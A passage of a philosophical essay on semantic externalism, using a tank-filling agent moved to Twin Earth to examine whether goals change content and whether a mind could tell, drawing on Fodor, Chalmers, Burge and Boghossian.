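Temporal externalism does not help the agent decide what to do on Tuesday, because the agent cannot consult future usage. It can at best look for an action that would satisfy the goal however later usage settles the matter, which Field's rule already recommends. When the agent looks back, Field's account implies that Tuesday's tank neither satisfied nor failed the goal the agent had then, while temporal externalism implies that it definitely did one or the other.

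An agent that has spent a year pumping XYZ might be tempted to decide that "water" includes XYZ, which would turn a year of doubtful results into a year of success. On Jackman's view, it can do this only if it has reasons besides convenience and the broader meaning was already open to it. If it had firmly intended from the start to get H2O, a later decision would give it a new goal and leave the old one unachieved. Even with these limits, a free choice between two meanings is more troubling for a goal than for a zebra's name, because the agent would be choosing the standard by which to judge its own work.

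Use may never fully settle what a word refers to, because new cases can always arise. After XYZ there might be a third liquid that resembles both water and XYZ. Gary Ebbs has argued that use, past or future, can therefore never give a word a completely definite extension. Jackman replies that we can treat definiteness as something to bring about rather than as a prediction. A judge who must decide whether an old law covers a new kind of vehicle has to reach a decision and apply it consistently, but doesn't need to believe that the lawmakers foresaw the vehicle. An agent could likewise settle each question about its goal when it comes up.

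Later usage cannot settle every case. Jackman distinguishes Edwin, whose one source of information fits two descriptions, from a person who unknowingly uses one name for a pair of twins. Later usage can refine what Edwin's word refers to. The other person's name has two sources, and Jackman holds that no later usage could make it true that the name had always referred to just one twin. After many years the agent may be more like this person, with memories of two lakes that it takes to hold the same liquid, as Heal suggested of her traveller. Jackman is willing to adopt Field's account for such cases, and also for practices that split into two incompatible ones or die out before anyone resolves the conflict.

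A completely fixed system cannot refine its own usage, because it never learns that there is anything to refine. Its neighbours might do this for it if it still belongs to their community. But if people on Earth restrict "water" to H2O while those around the new lake extend it to XYZ, the community's usage has split, and neither group is entitled to say what the system's goal was all along. If everyone loses interest in the question, the goal will stay indeterminate for as long as the system runs.

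## What would satisfy the goal, and whether something in it stays constant

Whether a goal stays the same after a move depends partly on what would have satisfied it before the move. So far the candidates for what the agent wants in its tank have been H2O, XYZ or either, but few people who want water care about its chemistry. They want something to drink, wash in or keep a garden alive with, and "water" is a quick way of saying so.

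### What the words leave out

On the standard view of desire, an agent that wants water in its tank gets what it wants exactly when the tank holds water, regardless of who put it there or whether the agent finds out. The agent's feelings don't determine whether its desire is satisfied. Farokhi Kakesh imagines eating, blindfolded, something that tastes and smells just like chocolate cake but isn't. She would feel satisfied even though her desire for chocolate cake was unmet. Likewise, if the agent wanted H2O, a full tank of XYZ would leave its desire unmet even if it felt satisfied.

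Grant and Phillips-Brown challenge this view with the case of Millie, who is eating a cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. Nothing prevents her from drinking it, but she doesn't. They argue that people are disposed to do whatever they believe will satisfy their desires. If any milk at all would satisfy Millie's desire, she would be disposed to drink the spoiled milk. She isn't, so her desire must be more specific than what she says she wants.

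Grant and Phillips-Brown think that what Millie said was true but incomplete. One could reply that she misspoke and really wants only fresh milk, but they compare her with two people who both say they live in Paris. Brigitte lives just outside the city limits and would have to take her statement back if pressed. Yannick lives in the Marais, which is in Paris, and has nothing to take back. They think Millie is like Yannick.

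Defenders of the standard view have other replies. In Farokhi Kakesh's example, Jamie says he wants a Persian rug, meaning one for his living room, and his mother gives him one made to hang on a wall. David Braun would say that Jamie has two desires, and that the gift satisfies his desire for a Persian rug but not his desire for one to put in the living room. Farokhi Kakesh finds it implausible that the gift satisfies any of Jamie's desires. She holds that we can interpret his statement in two ways, and that, interpreted in the way he intends, he never wanted a wall hanging.

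Whoever is right, the words "keep water in the tank" may not give the goal's full satisfaction conditions. They could be short for keeping drinkable water in the tank, water from this lake, or anything the turbine can run on. Millie's behaviour shows which milk she wants because she knows the milk is spoiled. The agent's behaviour would be comparable evidence only if it had read a chemical report first.

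We also can't identify the goal by what ends the agent's activity. In *Desire and Satisfaction*, Shaw (2020) distinguishes two things we might mean by saying that a desire is satisfied, either that its content is true or that it has ended in the normal way, as hunger ends when someone eats enough. A person with an insatiable desire to eat can be eating, which makes the content true, while the desire continues. Shaw also repeats Wittgenstein's joke at Bertrand Russell's expense. If a desire is for whatever ends it, then someone who loses his appetite for an apple because of a punch in the stomach must have wanted the punch. Similarly, the agent's pump stops when the gauge reads full, so a gauge jammed at full would also stop it.

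Shaw thinks it plausible that when a desire ends in the normal way, its content is true. This could be a problem for an externalist, because the agent's pumping seems to end normally when the tank is filled with XYZ. But Shaw uses "normal" to refer to what the mechanism is for, not what usually happens. So the externalist can reply that the pump is for supplying H2O, which brings back the dispute over how to describe its function.

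### Three people beside the lake

Suppose three people live near the agent on Earth, and all say they want water. Ines wants it for an experiment that works only with H2O. Joe is stocking a pond with fish from the lake and wants the pond to hold whatever liquid is in the lake. Martha is thirsty. One night someone moves all three to Twin Earth, along with Joe's empty pond.

| | What would satisfy the goal | XYZ from the new lake | H2O sent from Earth |
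|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | H2O | No | Yes |
| Joe | Whatever fills the lakes nearby | Yes | No |
| Martha | Anything that relieves thirst | Yes | Yes |

Only Ines has the kind of goal that the debate about slow switching is about. On the first morning she still wants H2O. If she thinks of it only as "water", her thought might come to be about XYZ after a long stay. If she thinks of it as a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, a change in her concept of water would not affect her goal, unless the new planet also had lookalikes of hydrogen and oxygen.

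For Joe, as under Putnam's floating rule, the move immediately changes which liquid would satisfy his goal. He might even say that his goal hasn't changed, since he wanted the local liquid before and still does. He would be happy to learn about the move before he filled his pond, because he could then refuse the delivery from Earth.

Martha wants water only as a means. Her desire for water might start out being about H2O and slowly come to be about XYZ, but her desire to stop being thirsty stays the same. This weakens one argument for slow switching, which is that a settled traveller can hardly have failed to get the drink he wanted every day for forty years. If he was like Martha, he could have failed to get H2O every day and still have got everything he wanted it for, which makes the failure easier to believe.

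Joe's and Martha's goals may still depend on their surroundings in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we describe water as the clear liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes, the words "liquid", "sky" and "lake" may also have wide content. There could be a planet where sand behaves so much like a liquid that nobody can tell the difference, and Joe's duplicate there would want his pond full of sand.

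Putnam's sort of argument seems to apply much less to some words. Chalmers suggests in *Twenty-First Excursus* that it does not extend to the core uses of "friend", "action", "conscious", "cause", "two" or "and". He sets aside cases where the speaker defers to a community, since almost any word can then differ in what it applies to. If he is right, and Martha does not defer to anyone about the word "friend", moving her could leave her without two friends but could not change what it is to want two friends.

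If a goal like Ines's does change, we may ask what happened to the old one. Derek Parfit described a person who wants to swim when the Moon rises, but only if he still wants to then. If he loses the desire and stays at home, Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley say that the earlier desire was neither satisfied nor frustrated but cancelled. Farokhi Kakesh says that the desire was frustrated, although the person was not. Suppose that an agent on Earth adopts the goal of having a full tank of water in ten years, and that by then its concept of water has come to stand for XYZ. If it then has a tank of XYZ, Farokhi Kakesh's view implies that the original goal was frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley could say that the goal was cancelled, but only if the agent had wanted the water on the condition that it would still want it. Unlike Parfit's swimmer, who knows that he has lost interest, a thinker may not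 notice when the content of its goal shifts.

### A function from surroundings to goals

Many people feel that something in Ines's goal must stay the same even if its object changes. Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, count this in favour of narrow content, since our contents seem to stay with us whatever environment we are in. But if the agent and its duplicate on Twin Earth have the same narrow content, that content cannot simply be about H2O or XYZ.

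Jerry Fodor proposed in 1987 that narrow content is a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that gives one output for each input. The input is the thinker's surroundings and the output is a wide content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the surroundings have to include those in which the thinker acquired the concept, because otherwise Oscar's thoughts would change as soon as he landed on Twin Earth. If *N* is the narrow content of the goal "keep water in the tank", then:

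- *N*(learned on Earth, living on Earth) = the tank holds H2O
- *N*(learned on Twin Earth, living on Twin Earth) = the tank holds XYZ
- *N*(learned on Earth, moved to Twin Earth last night) = the tank holds H2O
- *N*(learned on Earth, moved to Twin Earth forty years ago) = the tank holds XYZ, if slow switching happens and the new concept replaces the old

On this account, the agent has the same narrow goal in every case. The move changes the input, and theories of what fixes content disagree about some of the outputs.

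Fodor saw that *N* is an odd sort of content. A tank of XYZ neither satisfies nor fails to satisfy *N* until someone specifies the surroundings. We also can't state *N* in English, because English words have wide content. Fodor called the result "a 'no content' account of narrow content", in a passage that Stich quotes in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*. By 1994 Fodor no longer thought that narrow content was important for psychology.

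Ned Block also objected that we can't work out what the agent's goal would be in other surroundings until we know what counts as having the same inner state there. If having the same physical symbol is enough, then in some worlds that symbol stands for steel, and *N* gives the goal of keeping steel in the tank. If the symbol must also stand for H2O, then *N* gives H2O everywhere and the duplicates no longer share *N*. We could require the symbol to have the same narrow content, but narrow content is what we were trying to explain.

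### Chalmers's two dimensions

In *The Components of Content* (2002), David Chalmers avoids Block's question by asking what the thinker, as he is, ought to conclude if the world turned out to be a certain way, rather than what a thought would mean elsewhere. Chalmers calls each fully detailed way the world could turn out a scenario. Each scenario marks a person and a time, so that the thinker knows where in it he is supposed to be.

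If Oscar accepts that the liquid in the lakes around him is, and always has been, XYZ, he should conclude that water is XYZ. This is compatible with Putnam's anchored rule, which is about what would have been water if the lakes had held something else. Chalmers defines a thought's epistemic content, which is narrow, by what the thinker should conclude on accepting that the world is a certain way, and its subjunctive content, which is often wide, by whether the thought would have been true if the world had been different.

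Oscar and his twin agree about every scenario. Each would say his pool contains water if the lakes and the pool all held H2O, or if they all held XYZ, but would deny it if the lakes held XYZ and only the pool held H2O. Chalmers thinks that even a brain in a vat, receiving artificial signals that matched Oscar's experiences, would give the same answers. Unlike Fodor's function, epistemic content can be true or false by itself, because it assigns a truth value to each scenario.

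Chalmers notes briefly that desires need something more complicated than a list of scenarios. If someone wishes to be two inches taller, such a list would make his wish impossible to fulfil, because in no scenario is he two inches taller than he is in that scenario. We need one scenario to settle how tall he is and a second world to compare with it. Chalmers suggests that the content of desires is therefore "perhaps more deeply two-dimensional" than the content of beliefs.

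The tank goal works in the same way. Let *V* be a scenario that says how things actually are, and *W* an outcome that we want to judge. As a first approximation:

*G(V, W) = satisfied if the tank in W holds the liquid that fills the lakes around the agent in V, and not satisfied otherwise.*

| How things actually are (*V*) | Outcome (*W*): a tank of H2O | Outcome (*W*): a tank of XYZ |
|---|---|---|
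| Earth: the lakes have always held H2O | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Twin Earth: the lakes have always held XYZ | Not satisfied | Satisfied |

The agent on Earth and its duplicate on Twin Earth have the same table. Their wide goals differ because each agent's actual surroundings determine which row applies, and their surroundings differ.

Neither row fits the agent on its first morning after the move, when the lakes around it are not the ones it learned from. The formula would wrongly treat the agent like Joe and switch its goal overnight. Chalmers warns that such descriptions are only a rough guide, and that the real function depends on what the thinker should conclude about each scenario. If the agent accepted that someone had moved it last night from a planet of H2O to a planet of XYZ, and should then say that the new lake does not hold water, that row gives H2O. A separate row, for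 an agent moved forty years ago, might give XYZ.

Because the time is part of the scenario, a wholly fixed system could pass from a scenario for which its function gives H2O to one for which the same function gives XYZ just by staying where it is, with no new records. To have epistemic content on this account, though, a system must be the sort of thing that could draw conclusions about scenarios, which a float valve is not.

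An agent with a growing memory raises the opposite worry, that its narrow goal might change too often. Stephen White's 1982 proposal, which is similar to Fodor's, defined narrow content in terms of thinkers who function in exactly the same way. Block objected that narrow content would then change whenever a thinker acquired a new belief. The agent would have a new narrow goal every time it recorded the water level. Chalmers replies that on his own account, a new belief usually changes only which scenario the thinker takes to be actual, not what the thinker would conclude about any given scenario.

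Chalmers treats deference in the same way. Bert's concept of arthritis picks out whatever the community in the scenario calls "arthritis". By this reasoning, if Ruth defers to the doctors of the day and they gradually widen their use of the word, her narrow goal stays the same but comes to cover more ailments.

### Duplicates who act alike

The main argument for caring about narrow content is that we need it to explain behaviour psychologically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Fodor's version in three premises: beliefs and desires cause behaviour because of their content, a thing's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic features, and wide content is not an intrinsic feature. So if content is to explain behaviour, there must be narrow content too. The second premise draws on the point that duplicates would get the same results if they were in the same place. Similarly,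 an astronaut who can lift more on the Moon than someone else can on Earth is not therefore stronger.

Chalmers argues from cases rather than from a general principle about causes. If his trousers catch fire while you are watching, you and he both believe that those trousers are on fire, but only he jumps into a river. Conversely, two people who each think "I am hungry" have thoughts about different people, yet both look for food. Chalmers concludes that changing wide content while keeping narrow content the same makes no difference to what people do, whereas changing narrow content often does. Similarly, we understand why a child who expects Santa Claus on Christmas Eve is excited, even though there is no Santa for her thoughts to be about.

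Externalists reply that Fodor's second premise is false or irrelevant. Burge accepts that causes act locally but denies that a science must classify things by their local features. Even if a surgeon could replace a heart with a similar organ whose function was to pump waste, biologists would still have good reason to call them different kinds of organ. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* also argues that Fodor is wrong about how sciences classify things, but concludes that psychology will most likely classify mental states by what is inside the thinker.

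Another reply concerns what psychology is supposed to explain. *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* describes the argument that psychologists have to use wide content because they specify behaviour partly by its surroundings. On this argument, they want to explain why Oscar drank water, not just why his arm moved. Chalmers answers that Oscar drank water because there was water in front of him, and that his twin would have drunk it too. He admits that only Oscar can *search* for water, because his twin's searches are for XYZ. But he follows Fodor in thinking that the connection between thinking about water and searching for it is conceptual, not causal. Calling something a search for water already implies that thoughts about water lie behind it, so citing those thoughts adds little to the explanation.

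Some externalists, such as Christopher Peacocke and Timothy Williamson, hold that relations to distant objects can still be indirectly relevant to behaviour. Preti proposes to reconcile externalism with everyday psychology by distinguishing causation from causal explanation. On such a view, an explanation could mention the agent's desire for H2O even if the inner state alone caused the behaviour.

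The argument gives good reason to think that the agent and its duplicate share something that explains why both start their pumps, but it is less clear that this is a goal. Two copies of a float valve also behave alike, and their construction explains this without our supposing that they want the same thing. Chalmers can answer that beliefs and desires make an action reasonable as well as causing it, for the native and the newcomer alike. That seems right for thinkers who reason about what to do, but it doesn't show that simpler machines share a goal.

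Duplicates may not even act alike. Chalmers discusses an argument that Justin Fisher published in 2007 about imaginary creatures called pulselings, whose brains work properly only because cosmic rays hit them a hundred times a second. Other creatures have brains that work only without the rays. For a moment, a pulseling driving a car could have a brain physically identical to the brain of one of these other creatures playing the saxophone. Their next movements would differ, and presumably their intentions differ already.

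Chalmers concedes that a creature's inner state at one moment does not settle its mental life. He falls back on the view that content depends on inner features together with local dispositions, meaning how one inner state leads to the next. The story of the relocated agent depends on the unstated assumption that the new planet doesn't change these dispositions. That assumption would fail for a pulseling moved to a planet without the rays, because the pulseling would soon stop working as it had before.

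### Mirror Man

The most detailed attack on narrow content is a 2018 book by Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne. In *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they start by pointing out that narrow content is too easy to find. If we assign the same content to every possible thought, duplicates will always share it. So a defender of narrow content has to say what else it must do. An obvious demand is that it should help to give each thought the right truth value.

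The two Oscars show that narrow content alone cannot determine whether a thought is true, since their matching thoughts can differ in truth. Defenders usually reply that a narrow content is true or false relative to a person. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne then describe Loop Lady, whose inner life repeats exactly, so she has matching thoughts at different times, some true and some false. Defenders can say that content is true relative to a person and a time. The final case is Mirror Man, whose left and right halves are perfect mirror images. In Jerzak's telling (2020, *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's Narrow Content*), his right side sees the philosopher Kit Fine and judges that he is human. At the same moment, his left side sees a perfect wax copy of Fine and makes the matching judgment, which is false.

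We could build a similar agent with a tank on each side and identical gauges. Each half wants *that* tank, the one on its own side, to be full. If the left tank is full and the right one is empty, one goal is satisfied and the other isn't, although the agent, the time and the narrow content are the same.

A defender of narrow content could also make truth relative to the individual thought. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne accept that this would work, but ask what purpose narrow content would then serve. If what we evaluate thoughts against can account for all the differences between them, we might as well give every thought the same content. They also argue that narrow content cannot explain which thoughts rationally support each other. Mirror Man's left-hand thought obviously follows from itself but not from his right-hand thought, yet any narrow content must be the same for both.

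Jerzak doubts that Mirror Man is a single thinker with two separate thoughts, and asks why he is not more like a pair of conjoined twins. He also complains that the book largely ignores the role of content in explaining and predicting behaviour, which is why many philosophers wanted narrow content. He suggests that internalists could let content depend on whether a thought is on the left or the right, which would be a very small concession compared with letting it depend on which liquid is in the lakes.

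Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, reply that internalists claim that a thought really represents something and that what is inside the thinker determines what it represents, not merely that we can assign contents to thoughts in a way that duplicates share. Assigning "2 + 2 = 4" to every thought satisfies the formal definition, but nobody's thought about a tank represents that 2 + 2 = 4. *Narrow Content and Parameter Proliferation* similarly argues that internalists have independent reasons to reject or amend the conception of content that the Mirror Man argument presupposes. These replies show that the argument does not refute every form of internalism, but internalists still have to say what the agent and its duplicate both represent, which was Fodor's original difficulty.

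Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects that many of the book's arguments are irrelevant because they do not separate indexical thoughts, such as "that is human", from other thoughts. But a goal that is not indexical, such as keeping water in the tank, faces a similar argument if Putnam was right that samples fix what "water" applies to. A mirror-image agent could have grown up with a lake of H2O on its left and a lake of XYZ on its right, so that each half learned "water" from the lake on its own side. The two halves would then have different goals but the same narrow content.

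### Is a constant function a constant goal?

Even if we accept Chalmers's table, two agents who share it may not share a goal. Two people playing chess against each other both want to win. The function is the same for both, since each goal is satisfied if the person who has it wins, but at most one of them can get what he wants. Now suppose that the newly arrived agent and a native duplicate have to share one tank, and that both have read the chemical reports. If the agent still wants H2O and the native wants XYZ, they will compete for the tank even though their tables match in every entry. Learning that the agent's function had stayed constant would not reassure the people on Earth who sent it to store H2O.

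The satisfaction conditions matter more than the function to anyone who wants to cooperate with an agent, rely on it or judge its work. The function is more useful for predicting how the agent will go about its task, at least until it learns something its duplicate would not. The function also shows how the satisfaction conditions would vary from place to place, which could be very useful to someone deciding where to send the agent.

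However, a goal's satisfaction conditions can change without the goal itself changing, as happens with goals containing "now", "here" and "my". According to Chalmers, the narrow content of "I" picks out whoever is at the centre of a scenario, "now" picks out the time there and "here" the place. If an agent has a standing goal to water the garden today, only Monday's watering satisfies it on Monday and only Tuesday's on Tuesday, but we wouldn't say the agent had changed its mind overnight.

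| Goal | What can change its satisfaction conditions | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank now | The passing of time | Continually, without any move |
| Keep the lake here clean | A move | On arrival |
| Keep my tank full | Giving the goal to a different agent | Not through a move alone |
| Keep water in the tank | Living with a different liquid | Gradually, if at all |

"Here" is more complicated than the table shows. Someone who decides to clean up the lake here may be devoted to that particular lake, or may have a policy of looking after whichever lake is closest. The difference shows if she moves away. If she is devoted to the original lake, she will start to think of it as the one *there*, and may send money, whereas if she has the policy, she will start on the lake closest to her new home.

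A wholly fixed system cannot make this adjustment. If its stored instruction is to clean the lake here, the instruction applies to each new place the system enters. To keep aiming at the old lake, the system would have to replace "here" with something like "there", so it would no longer be fixed. A mind with this kind of goal must therefore change its thoughts to keep the same object after it moves. An agent with a growing memory could do this if it recorded the move and its program allowed it to rewrite its instructions.

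Putnam said that "water" has an indexical component too, so a goal for water could be like a policy of looking after whichever lake is nearest, or like devotion to a particular lake. Joe's goal was like the policy, since he wanted whatever was local and would have said so. Ines wanted a particular substance and would keep trying to get it from Earth. The agent with the tank may never have had to choose between the two. People who say "here" normally know when they have moved, so they can tell which lake they are looking after, but the agent uses "water" in its new home without knowing that there is anything to adjust.

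## Whether the mind could tell that its goals had changed

The agent could find out about its move by testing the lake or asking someone who knew, but not just by examining its own thoughts. People usually notice a change of mind by remembering that they used to want something else. But when the agent thinks about its tank, it uses the same word and imagines the same look and taste as it did on Earth. If a new concept has replaced the old one, the agent's memories may have changed along with its present thoughts, in which case comparing them would reveal no difference. If the agent has kept the old concept as well, it does not realise that it has two, because it expresses both as "water".

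Semantic externalism seems to conflict with the ordinary view that people know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. If the liquid in the lakes helps determine what a thought is about, perhaps nobody can know their own thoughts without testing that liquid's chemical composition.

### Judgments that make themselves true

Burge replied to this worry in the 1988 paper that introduced the traveller. Suppose someone judges, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet." Nobody can make that judgment without thinking that water is wet, so making it makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such judgments self-verifying. The judgment contains the thought it reports, so it cannot get the liquid wrong. Before the switch it correctly reports a thought about H2O, and after a complete switch it correctly reports a thought about XYZ.

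However, "I am here" is also true whenever anyone says it. A passenger who dozes on a train and says "I am here" each time she wakes is always right, but she cannot learn from this whether the train has moved. Similarly, the judgment about water is true before and after the switch, so its truth does not show whether its content has changed. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens pointed out in 1994 that knowing what one is thinking is different from being able to tell that thought apart from a similar one. Externalists generally concede that people can lack this comparative knowledge. Whether a goal has changed is a comparative question, so Burge's reply does not help the agent answer it.

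The reply also applies less fully to goals than to passing thoughts. Self-verifying judgments concern only what someone is thinking at that moment, whereas a standing goal persists while the agent is idle. "Thinking" here also means only having a content in mind, not necessarily believing or wanting it. In *Remembering Memory*, Bernecker (2025) argues that externalism leaves people with special authority about the contents of their thoughts but not about their attitudes to those contents. If so, the agent could be certain that it was thinking of a tank full of water, but could not tell by reflection alone that it wanted one.

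Some critics doubt that self-verifying judgments amount to knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* sets out an objection by Anthony Brueckner, using "water1" for the Earth concept and "water2" for the Twin Earth concept. If Oscar knows that he is thinking that water1 is wet, he should be able to work out that he is not thinking that water2 is wet. But he cannot be confident of this if he takes the possibility of a switch seriously.

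The usual answer is that we can know something without ruling out far-fetched possibilities. A driver who sees a barn can know it is a barn without checking that it isn't just a painted front, unless she is in a county full of painted fronts. This answer works for people who have never left Earth, but it helps the agent much less, because in its case the far-fetched possibility has happened.

Burge gave a further defence in 1996. People cannot evaluate their own reasons without knowing what those reasons are, so he thought that the role of judgments about our own thoughts in critical reasoning entitles us to rely on them. Peacocke asked whether we can instead use these judgments in critical reasoning only because something else already entitles us to them.

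Gary Ebbs argues that doubts of this kind undermine themselves. A sceptic who says he cannot tell which thought "water is wet" expresses has to use the word "water" to describe the two possibilities. If he does not know what he means by it, he is not justified in accepting his own premises. Brueckner replied that the sceptic can see that his premises are true whatever "water" means, and the two went on to dispute this. The agent can at least avoid the difficulty by asking about the liquids instead of the word, since it can investigate whether the stuff in this tank is the same as the stuff it used to pump.

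### The memory argument

Paul Boghossian argued in 1989 that, if externalism is true, Burge's self-verifying judgments were never knowledge in the first place. Suppose Oscar judges on Earth that he is thinking that water is wet. Someone then moves him to Twin Earth without his noticing, and a concept of XYZ eventually replaces his concept of water. He can no longer say what he was thinking that day, because he no longer has the concept he would need. Yet his memory is working normally. Boghossian's explanation, in a passage that Kraay quotes, is "not that he has forgotten, but that he never knew". Ludlow set the argument out in steps, which for Oscar are as follows:

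1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then he still knows later whatever he knew on Earth.
2. Oscar forgets nothing.
3. Oscar does not know later that he was thinking that water is wet.
4. Therefore, Oscar did not know this on Earth.

The conclusion is hard to accept because it implies that whether people know what they are thinking today can depend on whether someone moves them in the future. Boghossian took this as a reason to doubt externalism. Externalists have instead looked for a false premise, and each of the three has been rejected by some of them.

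The first premise is false if people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. Brueckner compared Oscar to a man who knows that there is a barn nearby and then drives into the county of fake barns. The man may still believe, correctly, that there is a barn nearby, but he no longer knows it. A switch could make Oscar lose knowledge in a similar way.

Bernecker rejects the assumption behind this premise, that remembering something is a way of knowing it. In *Précis of memory*, Bernecker (2010) points out that someone who hears convincing but misleading evidence against a fact may still remember it but no longer be justified in believing it, and so not know it.

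This does not defeat the argument, because we can restate it without mentioning knowledge. As de Sá Pereira explains, Bernecker's version starts from the premise that if Oscar forgets nothing, he can still think later whatever he truly thought on Earth. The second premise is that Oscar forgets nothing. But he cannot think later that water is wet, so he never thought it on Earth either. Bernecker argues that "forgets" changes its meaning between the premises. People can forget in a narrow sense, when their brains lose information, and in a wide sense, when a change in their surroundings deprives them of a concept. The second premise is true in the narrow sense, but the first is plausible only if Oscar also forgets nothing in the wide sense. This objection seems right, and it applies to Boghossian's original version too.

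Brueckner also questioned the second premise, arguing that someone who can describe a past thought only with the wrong concept has forgotten it. Kraay objects that not every failure of memory is forgetting. If a botched brain operation destroyed a patient's memories, we would not say that the patient had merely forgotten things. They disagree mainly about what counts as "forgetting", and given Bernecker's two senses, each can be partly right.

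Burge rejected the third premise. On his view Oscar keeps his old concept, so he can still remember, and therefore know, that he was thinking water is wet. But Oscar still could not tell by reflection that this memory is about a different liquid from the one in his glass.

Sanford Goldberg argues that a similar problem arises even without memory. Suppose someone tells Oscar about the switches, and he then says "I am thinking that water is wet." He realises that his words have two relevant interpretations, and he cannot choose between them by reflection alone. Goldberg concludes that Oscar does not know what he is thinking, even though making the judgment makes it true. Brueckner holds that Oscar lacks only comparative knowledge. On either view, an agent that learned it had been moved might become less sure of what it wanted.

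### When a memory gets its content

Burge's reply assumes that Oscar's memory keeps the content it had when he formed it. Bernecker calls this view pastism. He calls the rival view presentism, which holds that a memory's content depends on where the person is when recalling it. On a third view, which fits temporal externalism, the content also depends on the future. Tye and de Sá Pereira are presentists. Bernecker and Ludlow used to be presentists, but Bernecker became a pastist, and Ludlow came to think of a memory as extended in time, with stages that can have different contents, much as a road can be wide at one end and narrow at the other.

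In what Burge calls preservative memory, the causal link between a memory and the earlier thought works rather like the link between a pronoun and an earlier phrase. In "Anna bought a boat and it sank", "it" refers to the boat Anna bought, whatever other boats are nearby.

Tye objects that if we asked Oscar after the switch what he means by "water", he would point to XYZ, and so would the experts he now defers to. De Sá Pereira agrees, and doubts that someone who defers to experts on Twin Earth can have memories still linked to H2O. But these observations only show what Oscar means when he explains the word now. An English emigrant might point to an American robin when her neighbours ask what a robin is, but still think of the British bird when she remembers her father's garden.

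De Sá Pereira gives an example from his own life. As a child in Brazil, he believed there was a single species of big cat called an "ounce", and he once followed the footprints of a brown one. At college he learned that people use the word for both jaguars and pumas. Years later he took his son to a zoo, pointed to a jaguar, and said he remembered following the footprints of that animal, except that it had been entirely brown. The brown animal had been a puma. De Sá Pereira says that he misremembered although his brain had lost no information, and that only presentism explains this. A pastist could reply that he remembered the brown animal correctly and then drew a false conclusion about its species.

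In the 1990s, Bernecker and Ludlow both defended presentism by appealing to evolution, arguing that memory is useful because it adapts old information to present circumstances. De Sá Pereira thinks this argument could equally support pastism, since an elephant leading her herd through a drought needs to remember where the H2O is. Neither version is persuasive, because natural selection cannot favour one kind of content over another if the difference never affects what an animal does. If the content of the elephant's memory changed while her brain stayed the same, she would still walk to the same place, and the herd would be no better or worse off.

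Bernecker's more recent account makes the choice less stark. He holds that memory processes information as well as storing it. In his 2025 retrospect, he says that a memory's content need only be similar to that of the original thought, not identical, and he explains similarity in terms of entailment. By this standard, "the lake held XYZ" seems a poor match for "the lake held H2O", since neither entails the other. "The lake held a liquid" is a better match, because the original entails it. So the agent might genuinely remember that it wanted a liquid in its tank, even if it could no longer remember which one.

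Bernecker also denies that people can tell by reflection alone whether they are remembering something or only seem to be. A feeling of familiarity is not enough, because imagined events can feel familiar and real memories can feel unfamiliar. So even if the agent's original goal had not changed, the agent could not confirm this by examining its memory of adopting that goal.

Richardson argues that research on memory can help externalists answer Boghossian, and offers elements of a theory of what episodic memories represent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists distinguish episodic memory, roughly the recollection of events, from semantic memory, roughly the memory of facts. The agent's memory of the morning it first decided to fill the tank would be episodic. But the agent could forget that morning and still have the goal, just as people can keep a promise after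 forgetting when they made it. So a theory of episodic memory may explain what the agent remembers about its decision but not what its goal is about now.

### Rereading the instruction

Suppose the agent stores its goal as the sentence "keep water in the tank" and rereads it every morning. On a pastist view, rereading recovers the old content, so the agent reminds itself to keep H2O in the tank. On a presentist view, once the agent's concept has switched, it reminds itself to keep XYZ in the tank by reading the same sentence.

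The better answer may depend on how the agent uses the sentence. A British pint is 568 millilitres and an American pint is 473. Suppose a cook moved from London to Chicago twenty years ago and now rereads one of her London recipes, which calls for a pint of cream. If she buys an American pint, the dish will turn out wrong, because she is relying on what she worked out in London. She also has an old shopping list that says "a pint of milk", which she has followed every week since the move. By now it is probably a reminder to buy an American pint, since it would be odd to tell her that she had been buying too little milk for twenty years.

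If the agent treats its instruction like the recipe, as a record of something it decided earlier for good reasons, then rereading it should recover the old content. This reading would be natural if the agent had chosen H2O because only H2O would do. If the agent treats the instruction like the shopping list, and in effect decides again each morning to follow it, then its present concept supplies the content. The agent could also do both without noticing, by meaning to carry out its original decision while interpreting the words by reference to its new lake, as the cook would if she bought an American pint for her recipe.

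The cook can discover her mistake because the dish goes wrong or because a measuring jug shows both units. The agent has no similar way to discover that its goal has changed. A tank of XYZ looks right to it, and rereading the instruction will not help because it uses its present concepts to understand the instruction.

A wholly fixed system can consult the same instruction every day, but if it decides again to follow that instruction, the decision leaves no trace. On a pastist view, its goal would remain a goal for H2O. Presentism says that the system's present concept supplies the content, but this does not settle whether the goal changes, because the dispute is about whether that concept can change when nothing inside the system does.

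### Reasoning that changes the subject

An agent that has both concepts can mix them up in a single piece of reasoning. Boghossian (2010), in *The transparency of mental content revisited*, gives the example of Peter, a switched thinker. Peter remembers that a lake on Earth held water, thinks that the lake in front of him on Twin Earth holds water too, and concludes that the two lakes contain the same stuff. If "water" stands for H2O in his first premise and XYZ in his second, both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. Peter has made the same kind of mistake as someone who argues that banks lend money, that rivers have banks, and that rivers therefore lend money. Anyone who knows English can see the mistake in the argument about banks, but Peter could not find his own mistake however long he went over his argument.

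Boghossian thinks this creates a problem for externalism, because we normally distinguish errors of reasoning from errors of fact. Peter does not seem irrational, since he only lacks information about where he is. But on an externalist view he appears to have committed a simple fallacy. In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, Boghossian puts the problem as three claims that cannot all be true: rational people can avoid simple fallacies by reflection alone, Peter cannot avoid them this way, and Peter is rational.

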